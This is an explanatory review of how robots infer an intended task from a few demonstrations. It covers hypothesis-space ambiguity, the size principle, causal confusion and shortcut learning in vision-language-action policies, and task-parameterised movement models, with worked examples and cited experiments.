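# Inferring the intended task from a few robot demonstrations or videos

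## What a few demonstrations leave undecided

In learning from demonstration, also known as imitation learning, a person teaches a robot a task by performing it instead of writing a program. A demonstration is one recorded performance. The teacher guides the robot's arm, steers the robot by remote control, or does the task by hand in front of a camera. The earliest methods replayed the recording. This works on an assembly line where identical parts arrive in identical positions, but it fails when the parts or their positions change. To handle such changes, the robot has to generalise, which requires working out which aspects of the recording belonged to the task.

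The robot learns a policy, a function that turns what it observes into its next action. Features are measurable aspects of a scene or movement, such as an object's colour, the tilt of a cup or the hand's distance from a laptop. The intended task is what the teacher wants done in new situations. An incidental detail is a feature of the demonstration that isn't part of that task. One-shot imitation means performing a new task after a single demonstration, and few-shot imitation means doing so after a handful.

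A robot learning from demonstrations must work out how to move and what to imitate, two problems that are easy to confuse. The first is finding joint motions that bring the gripper around an obstacle and close it on a cup. To see the second, suppose a person lifts a green cup from the left side of a table and sets it beside the sink. A robot may reproduce the movement perfectly and still have no grounds for deciding whether to fetch green cups, any cups, or whatever stands on the left. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes this as the gap between what a person did in a particular scene and why. Many different tasks could produce the same sequence of actions, and the actions a task requires change with the scene.

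### Copying actions or inferring a reward

The most direct way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning. It trains a policy to closely match what the teacher did next at each recorded moment, given what the robot could observe. The procedure does not represent the purpose of the teacher's actions. A well-known weakness is drift, in which a small error takes the robot into a situation the teacher never entered. The robot has no example to follow there, so its next error is larger. With enough data, the method works well in conditions like those of training. Zandonati and colleagues say it usually requires hundreds or thousands of demonstrations per task, and that a new layout, different objects or extra clutter can still break a nearly perfect policy.

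The alternative is to infer what the teacher was trying to achieve and then plan for it in each new scene. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell defined in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function scores behaviour by how well it matches what the teacher wants. It is usually a weighted sum of features, so learning the task means finding the weights. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give the example of a robot that carries coffee across a cluttered table. One weight would express how much it matters to keep the cup upright, and another how much it matters to stay clear of the laptop. The score of a whole movement, or trajectory, is the sum of the scores at each moment.

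People are not perfectly optimal, so the robot needs a model of how imperfect behaviour relates to the reward behind it. Most of this literature uses the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model. It makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × reward of the trajectory)

Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and probability rises exponentially with reward. The parameter β expresses how close to optimal the teacher is. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the teacher's behaviour is fully random at β = 0 and becomes optimal as β grows without limit. If the rewards of two trajectories differ by one unit, the teacher is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the better one when β = 1, and about 20 times as likely when β = 3. The robot uses this model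 to look for the reward weights under which the recorded trajectories would have been likely.

Demonstrations do not determine a unique reward. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) call recovering the exact reward weights an ill-posed problem. Many weights make the demonstrated behaviour optimal, including all zeros, which make every behaviour equally good. The researchers therefore chose the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the average features of the demonstrations and adds no further preference. They tried this on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, describing each route by 22 counts such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. After discarding trips that were too short, too cyclic or too noisy, they fitted the model to a fifth of the remainder, roughly 1,850 trips, and tested its predictions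 on the other 7,403. With that many trips, much of what is peculiar to any one of them averages out. A household robot that has seen a task only twice cannot rely on this, because two trajectories will share many features by accident.

### The green ball

Bensch and Hellström's *On Ambiguity in Robot Learning from Demonstration* illustrates the difficulty with a robot in a room of balls and cubes, each red, green or blue. The teacher wants the robot to collect the balls, and uses a remote control to drive it to a green ball and make it grip. The paper assumes that the robot already knows how to grip and has recognised the demonstrated action as gripping, so it only has to work out what to grip.

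Two types and three colours make six kinds of object. Each possible intention is a set of kinds that the teacher would accept, and there are 63 such sets, excluding the empty one (2⁶ − 1). The robot's hypothesis space consists of all the tasks it treats as possible meanings of a demonstration. A demonstration rules out every set that does not contain the kind of object gripped. The green ball belongs to 32 of the 63 sets, so 32 remain after the robot sees it gripped.

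Half of those 32 sets contain the red ball, and half contain the red cube. If the robot has no preference among the sets, it has learned only that green balls are acceptable. Bensch and Hellström liken this to rote learning. Each new kind of object demonstrated halves the number of remaining sets, but objects that resemble it become no more likely to be acceptable. Adding a third attribute with four possible values raises the initial number of sets from 63 to 16,777,215.

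To generalise, a robot must therefore start from a narrower space of hypotheses. One simple restriction is to let each attribute be either a single value or "any". Type then has three options (ball, cube, any) and colour has four, which makes 12 hypotheses. Four of them fit the demonstration: a green ball, any ball, any green object, and any object. The restriction also excludes some intentions, such as "a blue or a green ball", which the robot cannot learn however much it is taught.

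Bensch and Hellström define ambiguity as the size of the current hypothesis space, so in this example it falls from 12 to 4. They distinguish it from other problems also called ambiguity, which come from poor colour vision, an object that hides part of the scene, or demonstrations that contradict one another. Even a human observer with perfect eyesight would face the ambiguity they describe. Removing sensors can remove it, because a robot that cannot see colour does not have to decide whether colour matters. Engineers had avoided the problem in roughly this way, by tailoring perception to one task at a time, but this does not work for a robot that is meant to learn many tasks, because some of them will depend on colour.

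Dropping the wildcards also removes ambiguity, by the numerical measure. Each hypothesis is then a single fully described object, so one demonstration leaves exactly one hypothesis. But the robot then learns to repeat the demonstration with every recorded attribute the same. The teacher seldom wants this, so the smaller hypothesis space usually excludes the intended task and is not useful when it does.

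### Weighing the four readings

Four readings fit the demonstration, and the robot still has to act. Bayes' rule can rank them. Each reading's probability before the demonstration is multiplied by the probability of seeing that demonstration if the reading were true, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. The illustrative calculation below starts with equal probabilities for every reading.

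The second factor requires an assumption about where demonstrations come from. The psychologists Tenenbaum and Griffiths proposed that a learner may treat each example as a random draw from the objects that the true concept allows, so a hypothesis that allows three objects gives each a probability of one third. When two hypotheses both fit, the one that allows fewer objects gains support, and its advantage multiplies with every further example. This is called the size principle. Navarro, Dry and Lee call the assumption behind it strong sampling in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*. Under the opposite assumption, weak sampling, an example can rule out a hypothesis but does not change the relative probabilities of those that remain.

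For the green ball, strong sampling gives the four readings weights of 1, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. These add up to 2, so halving them gives the probabilities in the table. The later columns cover the case where the teacher next grips a red ball.

| Reading | Objects allowed | Strong sampling, after the green ball | Strong sampling, after a red ball too | Weak sampling, after the green ball | Weak sampling, after a red ball too |
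|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green ball | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Any ball | 3 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Any green object | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Any object | 6 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

After one demonstration, the narrowest reading is the most probable and the intended one ranks third. A well-chosen second demonstration puts the intended reading first. The red ball rules out both readings that mention green. Of the two left, "any ball" is four times as probable, because the wider reading spreads its probability over twice as many objects in each demonstration. A blue ball next would make it eight times as probable. Repeating a demonstration without changing anything makes the robot more confident in the wrong reading. If the teacher had gripped another green ball instead of the red one, the probability of "green ball" would have risen from 0.50 to 0.72 and that of "any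 ball" would have fallen to 0.08.

Without the sampling assumption, "any ball" and "any object" are equally well supported after the red ball, and still are after a hundred balls of every colour. The broadest reading permits everything, so no correct demonstration can contradict it. Bensch and Hellström make the same point with a robot that can distinguish 100 colours and a teacher who wants only green balls. If the robot's hypotheses allow any combination of colours, showing it green balls never rules out the other 99, because demonstrations eliminate only hypotheses that are too narrow. To rule out a reading that is too broad, the robot needs an example of what not to do, a restriction built in beforehand, or a preference for narrower readings, such as the size principle.

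It has a weakness in robotics, which appears when the calculation is rerun with two object types and 100 colours. "Any ball" now allows 100 objects, and after one green ball its probability is below 0.01, while "green ball" has 0.66 and "any green object" 0.33. The teacher has done nothing different, but the robot is surer that colour matters because its colour sensor is finer. A red ball in the second demonstration fully corrects this, bringing "any ball" back to 0.80, so the weakness matters most when there is only one demonstration.

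### Copying too much and generalising too far

A robot copies too much when it treats an incidental detail as part of the task, such as when it picks up only green balls although the teacher wanted balls of every colour. It generalises too far when it ignores a feature the teacher cared about, such as when it picks up cubes as well as balls. Changes that make one error less likely tend to make the other more likely.

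Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, ran into both. Their learner infers rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always avoid this", "eventually do that" and "not this before that". They compared two ways of scoring a candidate set of rules. One follows the size principle and doubles the score for each extra rule that the demonstrations obey. The other checks only whether the demonstrations obey the rules. In a simulated task in which an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order, the plain check generalised too far, favouring simple formulas that every demonstration satisfied and that required very little. The size-based score did better at recovering the complete rule.

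The opposite error appeared when people set a real dinner table. Six participants gave 71 demonstrations with up to eight pieces of tableware. The true rules required the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl, and they left the cutlery free. Under one of the two sets of prior assumptions that Shah and colleagues tried, the best-scoring answer also required the fork before the spoon. Only four of the 71 demonstrations broke this extra rule. The scoring let one violation cancel four cases of compliance, so four violations were too few to eliminate it. A robot that obeys the extra rule still sets the table correctly, so Shah and colleagues count it as over-constraining rather than incorrect, but the rule would matter more if the robot could not find a fork. Seventy-one demonstrations is far more than "a few", so the result shows that more demonstrations alone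 do not remove a detail that most teachers happen to share. With the other set of prior assumptions, the true rules were always among the five best candidates.

### How far to trust the sampling assumption

The fork and the spoon illustrate a doubtful assumption in the size principle, that each demonstration is an independent draw from everything the task allows. Seventy-one performances by six people with settled habits are not independent draws of that kind. Navarro and colleagues give the example of a drinker in Australia whose first four beers all have an alcohol content of 4.5 or 4.6 per cent. If these were independent draws from the world's beers, the drinker would have strong evidence that all beer lies between 4 and 5 per cent. But all four are Australian and two are the same brand, so a Belgian beer at 8.5 per cent should not be very surprising. They propose a mixture, in which each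 example is a strong sample with some probability and otherwise provides no evidence about which of the remaining hypotheses is right. In two experiments, most people generalised as if they assumed such a mixture, though the proportions varied widely between individuals.

For the green and red balls, the mixture with equal weights gives "any ball" a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.80. The ranking stays the same but the confidence is lower, which seems about right for a teacher who may have steered the robot to the closest ball.

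Teachers can also help by choosing examples that separate the intended concept from its rivals, instead of sampling at random. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first published in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues point out that {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally probable as random draws of even numbers, yet nobody who wanted to teach the concept would choose the first. To see whether people choose helpfully when they demonstrate behaviour, they had 60 participants move through a grid with three possible goals. Some participants only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner which goal it was. On the trials where the choice of route could reveal the goal early, participants who were showing the goal took the revealing route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

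In a second experiment, participants had to convey which colours of tile were safe to step on. Those who were showing made detours across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned better from these performances than from efficient ones, even though it treated them as ordinary attempts at the task. Such demonstrations are a problem for behaviour cloning, because a robot that copies actions would also copy the loops that help to reveal the reward.

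### Where the missing information could come from

The calculation for the green ball also assumed that all tasks were equally likely at the start, but a robot need not assume this. A learner's task prior is how likely it considers each task before seeing the demonstration. Suppose the robot initially considers "any ball" four times as likely as each of the other readings, perhaps because people who tidy a room rarely sort by colour. After the single green ball, "any ball" is the most likely reading, at 0.44, followed by "green ball" at 0.33. A moderate prior can thus substitute for a second demonstration, but this one would have misled the robot if the teacher had wanted only green balls.

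The more possible tasks a robot can consider, the more it needs prior knowledge to choose among them. Zandonati and colleagues represent a task as a short computer program that sets goals, their order and the constraints on them. They note that so many programs can describe one demonstration that the search degenerates without a prior. The robot needs something besides the recording to favour some interpretations over others, and researchers disagree about what that should be.

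One view is that the structure of the demonstrations is enough to identify the task, provided the robot analyses what stays fixed, what varies and how the objects move relative to one another. Another is that robots should learn to interpret demonstrations by practising on many other tasks for which the right interpretation is known. A third is that the robot should use language and general knowledge to determine what matters, through an instruction from the teacher or a model trained on text and images that already reflects what people usually care about. The fourth, which Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) defend in *Asking Smarter Questions*, is that the robot should work out what the teaching left open and ask the teacher about it, for example whether a blue ball would do.

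## How robots come to copy incidental details

Most trained policies do not keep a list of possible readings with a probability for each, as the calculation for the green ball did. Training adjusts a network's weights until its output matches the recorded actions, regardless of which reading produces the match. An incidental detail can therefore control the robot if it predicts the teacher's actions as well as the real cause does. Robots that infer a reward may also attribute the teacher's behaviour to a feature that happened to accompany it if they cannot represent the feature the teacher cares about.

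### The bowl beside the cup

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a person teaching a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup with a bowl always to its left. Suppose the gap is always 20 centimetres. "Reach for the cup" and "reach 20 centimetres to the right of the bowl" then produce identical movements, and so does any weighted average of the two. If someone later slides the bowl 30 centimetres further left, a robot that follows the cup still finds it, one that follows the bowl misses by 30 centimetres, and one that averages the two equally misses by 15.

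Dai and colleagues express this as a regression problem. The matrix M holds everything the robot observed, with one row per recorded moment, and U holds the teacher's actions. Learning means finding weights W for which MW = U. When some of the observations always change together, there are non-zero matrices V for which MV = 0, and W + V then fits the recordings exactly as well as W does. Further demonstrations add rows to M, but however many are added, MV remains zero as long as the bowl stays in the same place beside the cup. The error appears only when the bowl's position relative to the cup changes, because V then affects the robot's movement.

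In a real kitchen the gap would vary by a centimetre or so, which could in principle help show which interpretation is right. But the teacher's hand movements probably vary by about as much, so a robot would need a great many demonstrations to learn anything from the variation.

### More information, worse driving

Researchers call this mistake causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a car that learns to drive by behaviour cloning. The camera images show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light and the braking nearly always coincide in the recordings, a policy can achieve a low error by braking only when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so this policy would not brake for a pedestrian. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard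 masked would have to use the pedestrian instead. Unlike the bowl, which was beside the cup by chance, the light is a consequence of the action itself, and traces of recent actions appear in almost any recording.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to what the policy observed in two simulated control problems and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. The comparison policies had the same networks and demonstrations but no usable record of the previous action. All the policies reached almost zero error on demonstrations held back from training. The comparison policies approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations increased, while the policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had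 lower error on the held-back demonstrations but still played worse.

Earlier results from a realistic driving simulation show the same pattern. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one that didn't, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had almost twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The usual check, testing a policy on held-back demonstrations, cannot reveal causal confusion because those demonstrations contain the same coincidence as the training data. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for the version in which the misleading cue is the previous action, and describes it as widespread.

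To address this, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could run with any subset of its inputs switched off, then looked for the subset that worked. The robot either tried different subsets and recorded the total reward, or asked the expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions. On the two control problems, tens of trials were enough to identify the true causes of the expert's actions. Both methods use evidence from outside the recordings, as the regression argument would lead us to expect.

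### Shortcuts in large robot policies

A policy trained on very many tasks can still rely on incidental details, although details that are constant in one task will differ in others. The largest robot policies today are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded episodes. In simulation, they told three such models to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can. The collection pools many smaller datasets, each with its own scenes, camera positions and tasks. The look of a scene therefore indicates which tasks are likely, and a policy can rely on it instead of the instruction.

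Xing and colleagues measured this by further training π0, a widely used vision-language-action model, on demonstrations that always showed one object from one camera viewpoint and another object from a second viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, a real arm running the model succeeded in only 20% of tests. Its average shortcut score, a human rating of how far it attempted the task paired with that viewpoint in training, was 0.6.

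In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to more models and other incidental details. They gave a real two-armed robot 100 demonstrations of moving a green cup to the right and 100 of moving a purple cup to the left. In a harder version, a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the cup was purple. The crossed tests paired each instruction with the cue from the other task.

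| Misleading cue | Model | Success, pairing as in training | Success, crossed pairing | Followed the cue, crossed pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint (simulation) | π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| Viewpoint (simulation) | π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| Viewpoint (simulation) | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Cup colour (real robot) | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour (real robot) | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
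| Cup colour and towel (real robot) | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Cup colour and towel (real robot) | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, a policy that never failed under familiar conditions ignored its instruction every time the cue conflicted with it. SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1 differ only in their pretrained vision-language model, yet after training on the same demonstrations, one followed the cue in about a quarter of the crossed tests and the other in all of them. The demonstrations are consistent with following either the instruction or the cue, and pretraining helps determine which one the policy follows. Model size does not predict the result, since SmolVLA is much smaller than π0. The real-robot figures come from one training run per condition, so the exact percentages are less certain than the contrast between them.

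*APT* (2026) argues that training favours relying on the scene over the instruction. Let ε be the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after the policy sees the image, measured as entropy. A policy that ignores the instruction can come within ε of the best achievable training loss. If every scene appears with only one instruction, ε is zero, and the policy can reach the best loss without reading the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained with its instructions hidden succeeded in 44.6% of attempts over 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions, so most of the apparent instruction-following was possible from the image alone.

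Robots can repeat a learned movement even when the instruction or the scene changes. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested four policies with instructions that named a different object, which was visible and within reach. The robot still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot made almost the same movement as before.

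Gerigk and colleagues also tried a remedy they call task scrubbing. During training, a small classifier learns to predict the task from the image features, while the image-processing part of the network is trained with the opposite signal. Its features therefore keep shifting, and the instruction becomes more dependable than the image features. With π0 in simulation, crossed success rose from 0% to 48% and the cue-following disappeared. With π0.5, the model from one of three training runs still followed the cue about 90% of the time, and average success under familiar conditions fell from 66% to 45%. They used crossed tests to choose the strength of the scrubbing, which requires knowing the misleading cue in advance. The method also needs an instruction that distinguishes the tasks, so it doesn't help a robot that has only watched someone move a cup.

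### When the robot lacks the feature that matters

The policies above had access to the instruction or the view of the cup but relied on something else. By contrast, the robot in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) had no way to represent what its teachers wanted. Twelve people each guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from the upper shelf of a cupboard, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's hypothesis space consisted of weightings of three features: the efficiency of the movement, the distance from the table, and closeness to the laptop within a fixed radius. Participants were told to keep the robot's hand away from their own body to avoid spilling coffee on their clothes, which no weighting of these features can express.

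Some movements that avoided the person also stayed well away from the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the task was to avoid the laptop. The inferred reward produces sensible behaviour as long as the laptop and the person stay where they are, but if someone takes the laptop away, nothing in the reward keeps the coffee away from the person.

Bobu and colleagues had designed their method to catch missing features. It relies on β, the teacher's degree of optimality in the noisily rational model, which researchers usually fix beforehand. Here the robot estimates it together with the weights, as follows:

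1. The robot generates 1,500 other trajectories that the arm could have taken.
2. For each weighting and each value of β, it computes how probable the demonstration is relative to those alternatives. The weightings all have the same overall length, because doubling the weights and halving β would otherwise give identical probabilities.
3. If the demonstration scores better than nearly all the alternatives under some weighting, a high β makes it probable, and the robot becomes confident in that weighting.
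4. If the demonstration scores poorly under every weighting, a high β makes it very improbable. The best explanation is then a β near zero. At β = 0 all the weightings predict the demonstration equally well, so the robot learns nothing from it.

A low β for every weighting thus suggests that the hypothesis space is missing something. The robot can then discard the demonstration or stop to ask.

The method often worked. When participants were told to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the right weighting. When they were told to protect their bodies, and sat or stood where avoiding the laptop could not also explain their demonstrations, the estimate of β was low throughout. The method failed in the case described above because the demonstration was close to optimal for avoiding the laptop. The estimate measures how well the best available hypothesis fits,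 so it can be high even when that hypothesis is wrong.

Other participants in the same arrangement took the shortest path around their body and ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence for these demonstrations was low. Pooling all 12 left the confidence low, with the laptop weighting slightly ahead. The participants who ignored the laptop supplied counterexamples that weakened the wrong conclusion, but no number of demonstrations could have led the robot to the right one, because its hypothesis space did not contain it.

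Low confidence is also an ambiguous warning, because a clumsy or merely natural demonstration can cause it even when the robot has the relevant feature. In another test, participants had to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot did have. The best movement under the robot's formula drops straight to the tabletop and then slides along it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single such demonstration left the robot without a clear answer, although all 12 together identified the feature. Giving the robot more features makes it less likely that one is missing, but Bobu and colleagues point out that a richer hypothesis space also makes it easier for some wrong hypothesis to fit.

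In another test, of a version for physical corrections, 12 participants pushed the robot's arm while it moved. When people tried to keep the cup upright and the robot had no feature for the cup's angle, a conventional learner changed other things instead, such as the height above the table. The confidence estimate significantly reduced these unwanted changes, but the robot still could not learn to keep the cup upright.

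### Which further demonstrations help

If two interpretations of a task predict a demonstration equally well, seeing it does not change how likely one is relative to the other. The robot can tell them apart only from a demonstration for which they predict different movements. In the cup example, that means moving the bowl to the other side or removing it.

Theoretical work on inverse reinforcement learning supports a similar conclusion. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, under a noisily rational model, behaviour in one environment does not determine the reward, but behaviour for the same reward in sufficiently different environments determines it up to a constant. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that if a learner can choose any environments, the number it needs grows only logarithmically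 with the number of states.

A rough calculation suggests that a teacher with little time can vary most incidental details by setting them at random. Suppose a scene has 20 such details, each with two possible values, and the teacher tosses a coin to set each one before every demonstration after the first. On average, 10 details will have kept the same value throughout after one further demonstration, 2.5 after three, and less than one after five. If the teacher repeats the task without changing the scene, all 20 will stay the same no matter how many demonstrations the teacher gives.

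Xing and colleagues tested a low-effort way to add variation. To the two sets of demonstrations that had tied each object to a viewpoint, they added a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The robot's shortcut score fell from 0.6 to 0 and its success in the swapped tests rose from 20% to 75%, even though neither of the original objects was shown from the other viewpoint. Breaking the link between viewpoint and task in part of the data was enough. Computer-generated images of each scene from the other camera position also helped, but less, with a shortcut score of 0.15 and 55% success.

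Variation can also do harm. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, the success of a smaller model in the swapped tests dropped to zero. Their mathematical account makes the reason clear. Take two equally large sets of demonstrations that share neither tasks nor viewpoints, and let C be the total variety within the sets, that is, the entropies in bits of the task and the viewpoint in each set, added up. The normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task, which measures how far one predicts the other, is then

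4 / (C + 4)

With one task and one viewpoint per set, C is 0 and the viewpoint predicts the task perfectly. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each set, combined independently, C is 8 and the measure falls to one third. The measure never reaches zero because the viewpoint still reveals which set a recording belongs to. The sets have to overlap to remove that clue, as they did with the third object.

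The largest experiment on the subject is *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), which used over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 test runs on real robots. With 16 environments and four objects in each, performance stopped improving at about 800 demonstrations, although over 6,400 were available. Training in more environments did help. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites the study's results for pouring water with one object per environment, where the score in unfamiliar environments rose from 0.14 after training in one environment to 0.74 after training in sixteen. Using four objects in each of the sixteen gave 0.73. *EgoVerse* (2026), which trained on video from cameras worn by people, also found that varying the scenes helped most reliably, while varying the demonstrators mattered more for folding clothes than for placing a cup on a saucer.

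These experiments use hundreds of demonstrations of a single task, so they show which kinds of variation matter but not how little variation is enough. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), extra demonstrations under conditions where a policy had failed improved its performance there, but its performance did not improve under most other combinations of camera position and table height, and it got worse under a few. Sometimes it is better to remove demonstrations. *CUPID* (2025) describes a robot that pulls books from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top. In the training set, each motion appeared more often with one background colour. After the researchers removed demonstrations that reinforced this link, the policy succeeded in 84% of trials.

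Robots can also copy incidental details in in-context imitation, where an already trained policy takes the demonstration as input. *In-context Robot Learning Made Simple* (2026) trained a policy on human videos paired with robot executions. When both came from nearly the same arrangement of objects, the policy learned to associate the task with that arrangement, and its performance fell sharply when the target object moved. Pairing videos with executions from other arrangements reduced the problem.

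### Generalising further than the teacher meant

Varying a detail teaches the robot to ignore it, which is a mistake if the teacher cared about it. One common technique is to distort the colours in the recorded images so that the policy stops depending on them. Dai and colleagues note that this misleads a robot whose user wants it to handle only objects of a certain colour. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023) therefore has the robot ask the user whether a feature such as a mug's texture matters before it makes altered copies of the demonstrations.

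A robot can also generalise too far without any deliberate variation. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) tested a vision-language-action model that had been trained further on robot demonstrations. The robot was shown one of four items, such as ketchup or mustard, and asked for each of the four in turn, with 20 trials per combination. It tended to pick up whatever was there, even when asked for a different item. The paper attributes this to the further training, which rewards accurate movements and gradually weakens the link between words and objects. Another possible cause is that, as with the green ball, no successful demonstration contradicts the broadest reading of the task, which here is to pick up whatever is present.

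A robot that infers a reward from demonstrations may identify the right feature but give it too much weight. In the user study of *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), people steered an arm past an obstacle towards a goal, and many found it hard to control. In several cases, inverse reinforcement learning weighted collision avoidance so heavily that the penalty for going near the obstacle outweighed the reward for reaching the goal, and the robot didn't even try to get there.

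## The view that structure in the demonstrations is enough

A policy trained from scratch has to learn even basic facts about manipulation from its recordings, such as that the place to set down a cup moves when the coaster moves. Some researchers think engineers should build such facts into the robot's software. Most household tasks, including ones the robot has never seen, involve bringing a hand or a tool into a particular position relative to an object. Limiting the robot to tasks of this form leaves far fewer possible interpretations of a demonstration, so a handful of demonstrations may be enough to identify the right one.

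### What stays the same while the scene changes

These researchers choose among the remaining readings using the variability principle, which holds that whatever the teacher keeps constant while the scene changes is part of the task, and whatever varies freely is not. Suppose a person drops a spoon into a bowl several times, moving the bowl each time. At the moment of release, the hand's distance from the edge of the table varies widely between demonstrations, but its distance from the bowl hardly varies. If the bowl had nothing to do with the task, this agreement would be a coincidence that becomes less likely with every demonstration. As with the size principle, the narrower reading, "within a centimetre of the bowl", is better supported than "anywhere on the table".

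Task-parameterised models turn the principle into a calculation, which Calinon (2016) sets out in *A Tutorial on Task-Parameterized Movement Learning and Retrieval*. The engineer attaches a frame of reference, meaning an origin and a set of axes, to each object that might matter. The robot then proceeds as follows:

1. It expresses every recorded hand position relative to every frame. In a frame with origin b and orientation matrix A, the position ξ becomes A⁻¹(ξ − b).
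2. For each stage of the movement, it fits a Gaussian distribution in each frame. The mean μ is the typical position relative to that object, and the covariance Σ describes the spread across demonstrations.
3. In a new scene, it converts each Gaussian back into room coordinates, with mean Aμ + b and covariance AΣAᵀ.
4. It multiplies the Gaussians together. The peak of the product is an average of the positions that the frames predict, in which a frame with a small spread has a large weight.

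Each stage has its own weights, so the hand can follow the cup while picking it up and the coaster while setting it down. Learning from 10 demonstrations with three frames typically takes one to three seconds on a laptop.

### Two objects and three demonstrations

An invented example shows how the weighting works. It covers only the moment when the teacher releases the spoon, and only positions along the table's length, in centimetres. There is also a jug on the table.

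| Demonstration | Bowl | Jug | Hand | Hand relative to bowl | Hand relative to jug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 51 | 21 | +1 | −30 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 0 | −20 |
| 3 | 60 | 99 | 59 | −1 | −40 |

Relative to the bowl, the hand's average position is 0, with a sample variance of 1. Relative to the jug, the average is −30 and the variance is 100. Now someone puts the bowl at 80 and the jug at 30. The bowl's frame predicts a release at 80, the jug's frame predicts a release at 0, and the robot combines them:

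position = (80/1 + 0/100) / (1/1 + 1/100) ≈ 79.2

The spoon lands 0.8 centimetres from the centre of the bowl, even though nobody told the robot that the bowl mattered and the bowl is further along the table than in any demonstration.

This result depends on the jug having moved independently of the bowl. If the jug had always stood 30 centimetres beyond the bowl, the variance would be 1 in both frames. The robot would then release the spoon at 40, halfway between the two predictions and far from the bowl. The same problem arose with the bowl that always stood beside the coffee cup. The robot would also be more confident. The variance of the product would fall from 0.99 to 0.5, because it depends only on the spread in each frame and not on the distance between the predictions. A robot that checked for conflicts would find two apparently precise predictions 80 centimetres apart, and could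 ask the teacher which frame was meant.

Irrelevant objects also keep a little weight. If ten of them had the jug's variance and all predicted a release at 0, they would pull the spoon 7.3 centimetres off centre. Calinon notes that the engineer must list the candidate frames, and that a longer list requires more demonstrations to rule out the irrelevant ones. In *Generalized Task-Parameterized Skill Learning*, Huang, Silvério and colleagues (2017) similarly complain that teachers fix the number of frames in advance, though some may be redundant or irrelevant.

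In return, the built-in frames let the model extrapolate. Calinon gave the same four demonstrations to a standard regression method that treated an object's position and direction as ordinary inputs. That method interpolated well, but for objects far from the demonstrated positions it produced movements closer to an average of the recorded ones. The task-parameterised model produced suitable movements in all the new situations Calinon tried.

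The robot can also use the spread across demonstrations to decide how firmly to hold its course. Calinon taught a two-armed robot to keep a cup level with one hand and to hold a sugar cube above the cup with the other. When someone moved one arm, the other followed. When someone pushed the robot in a way that affected neither requirement, it gave way.

### From positions to relations

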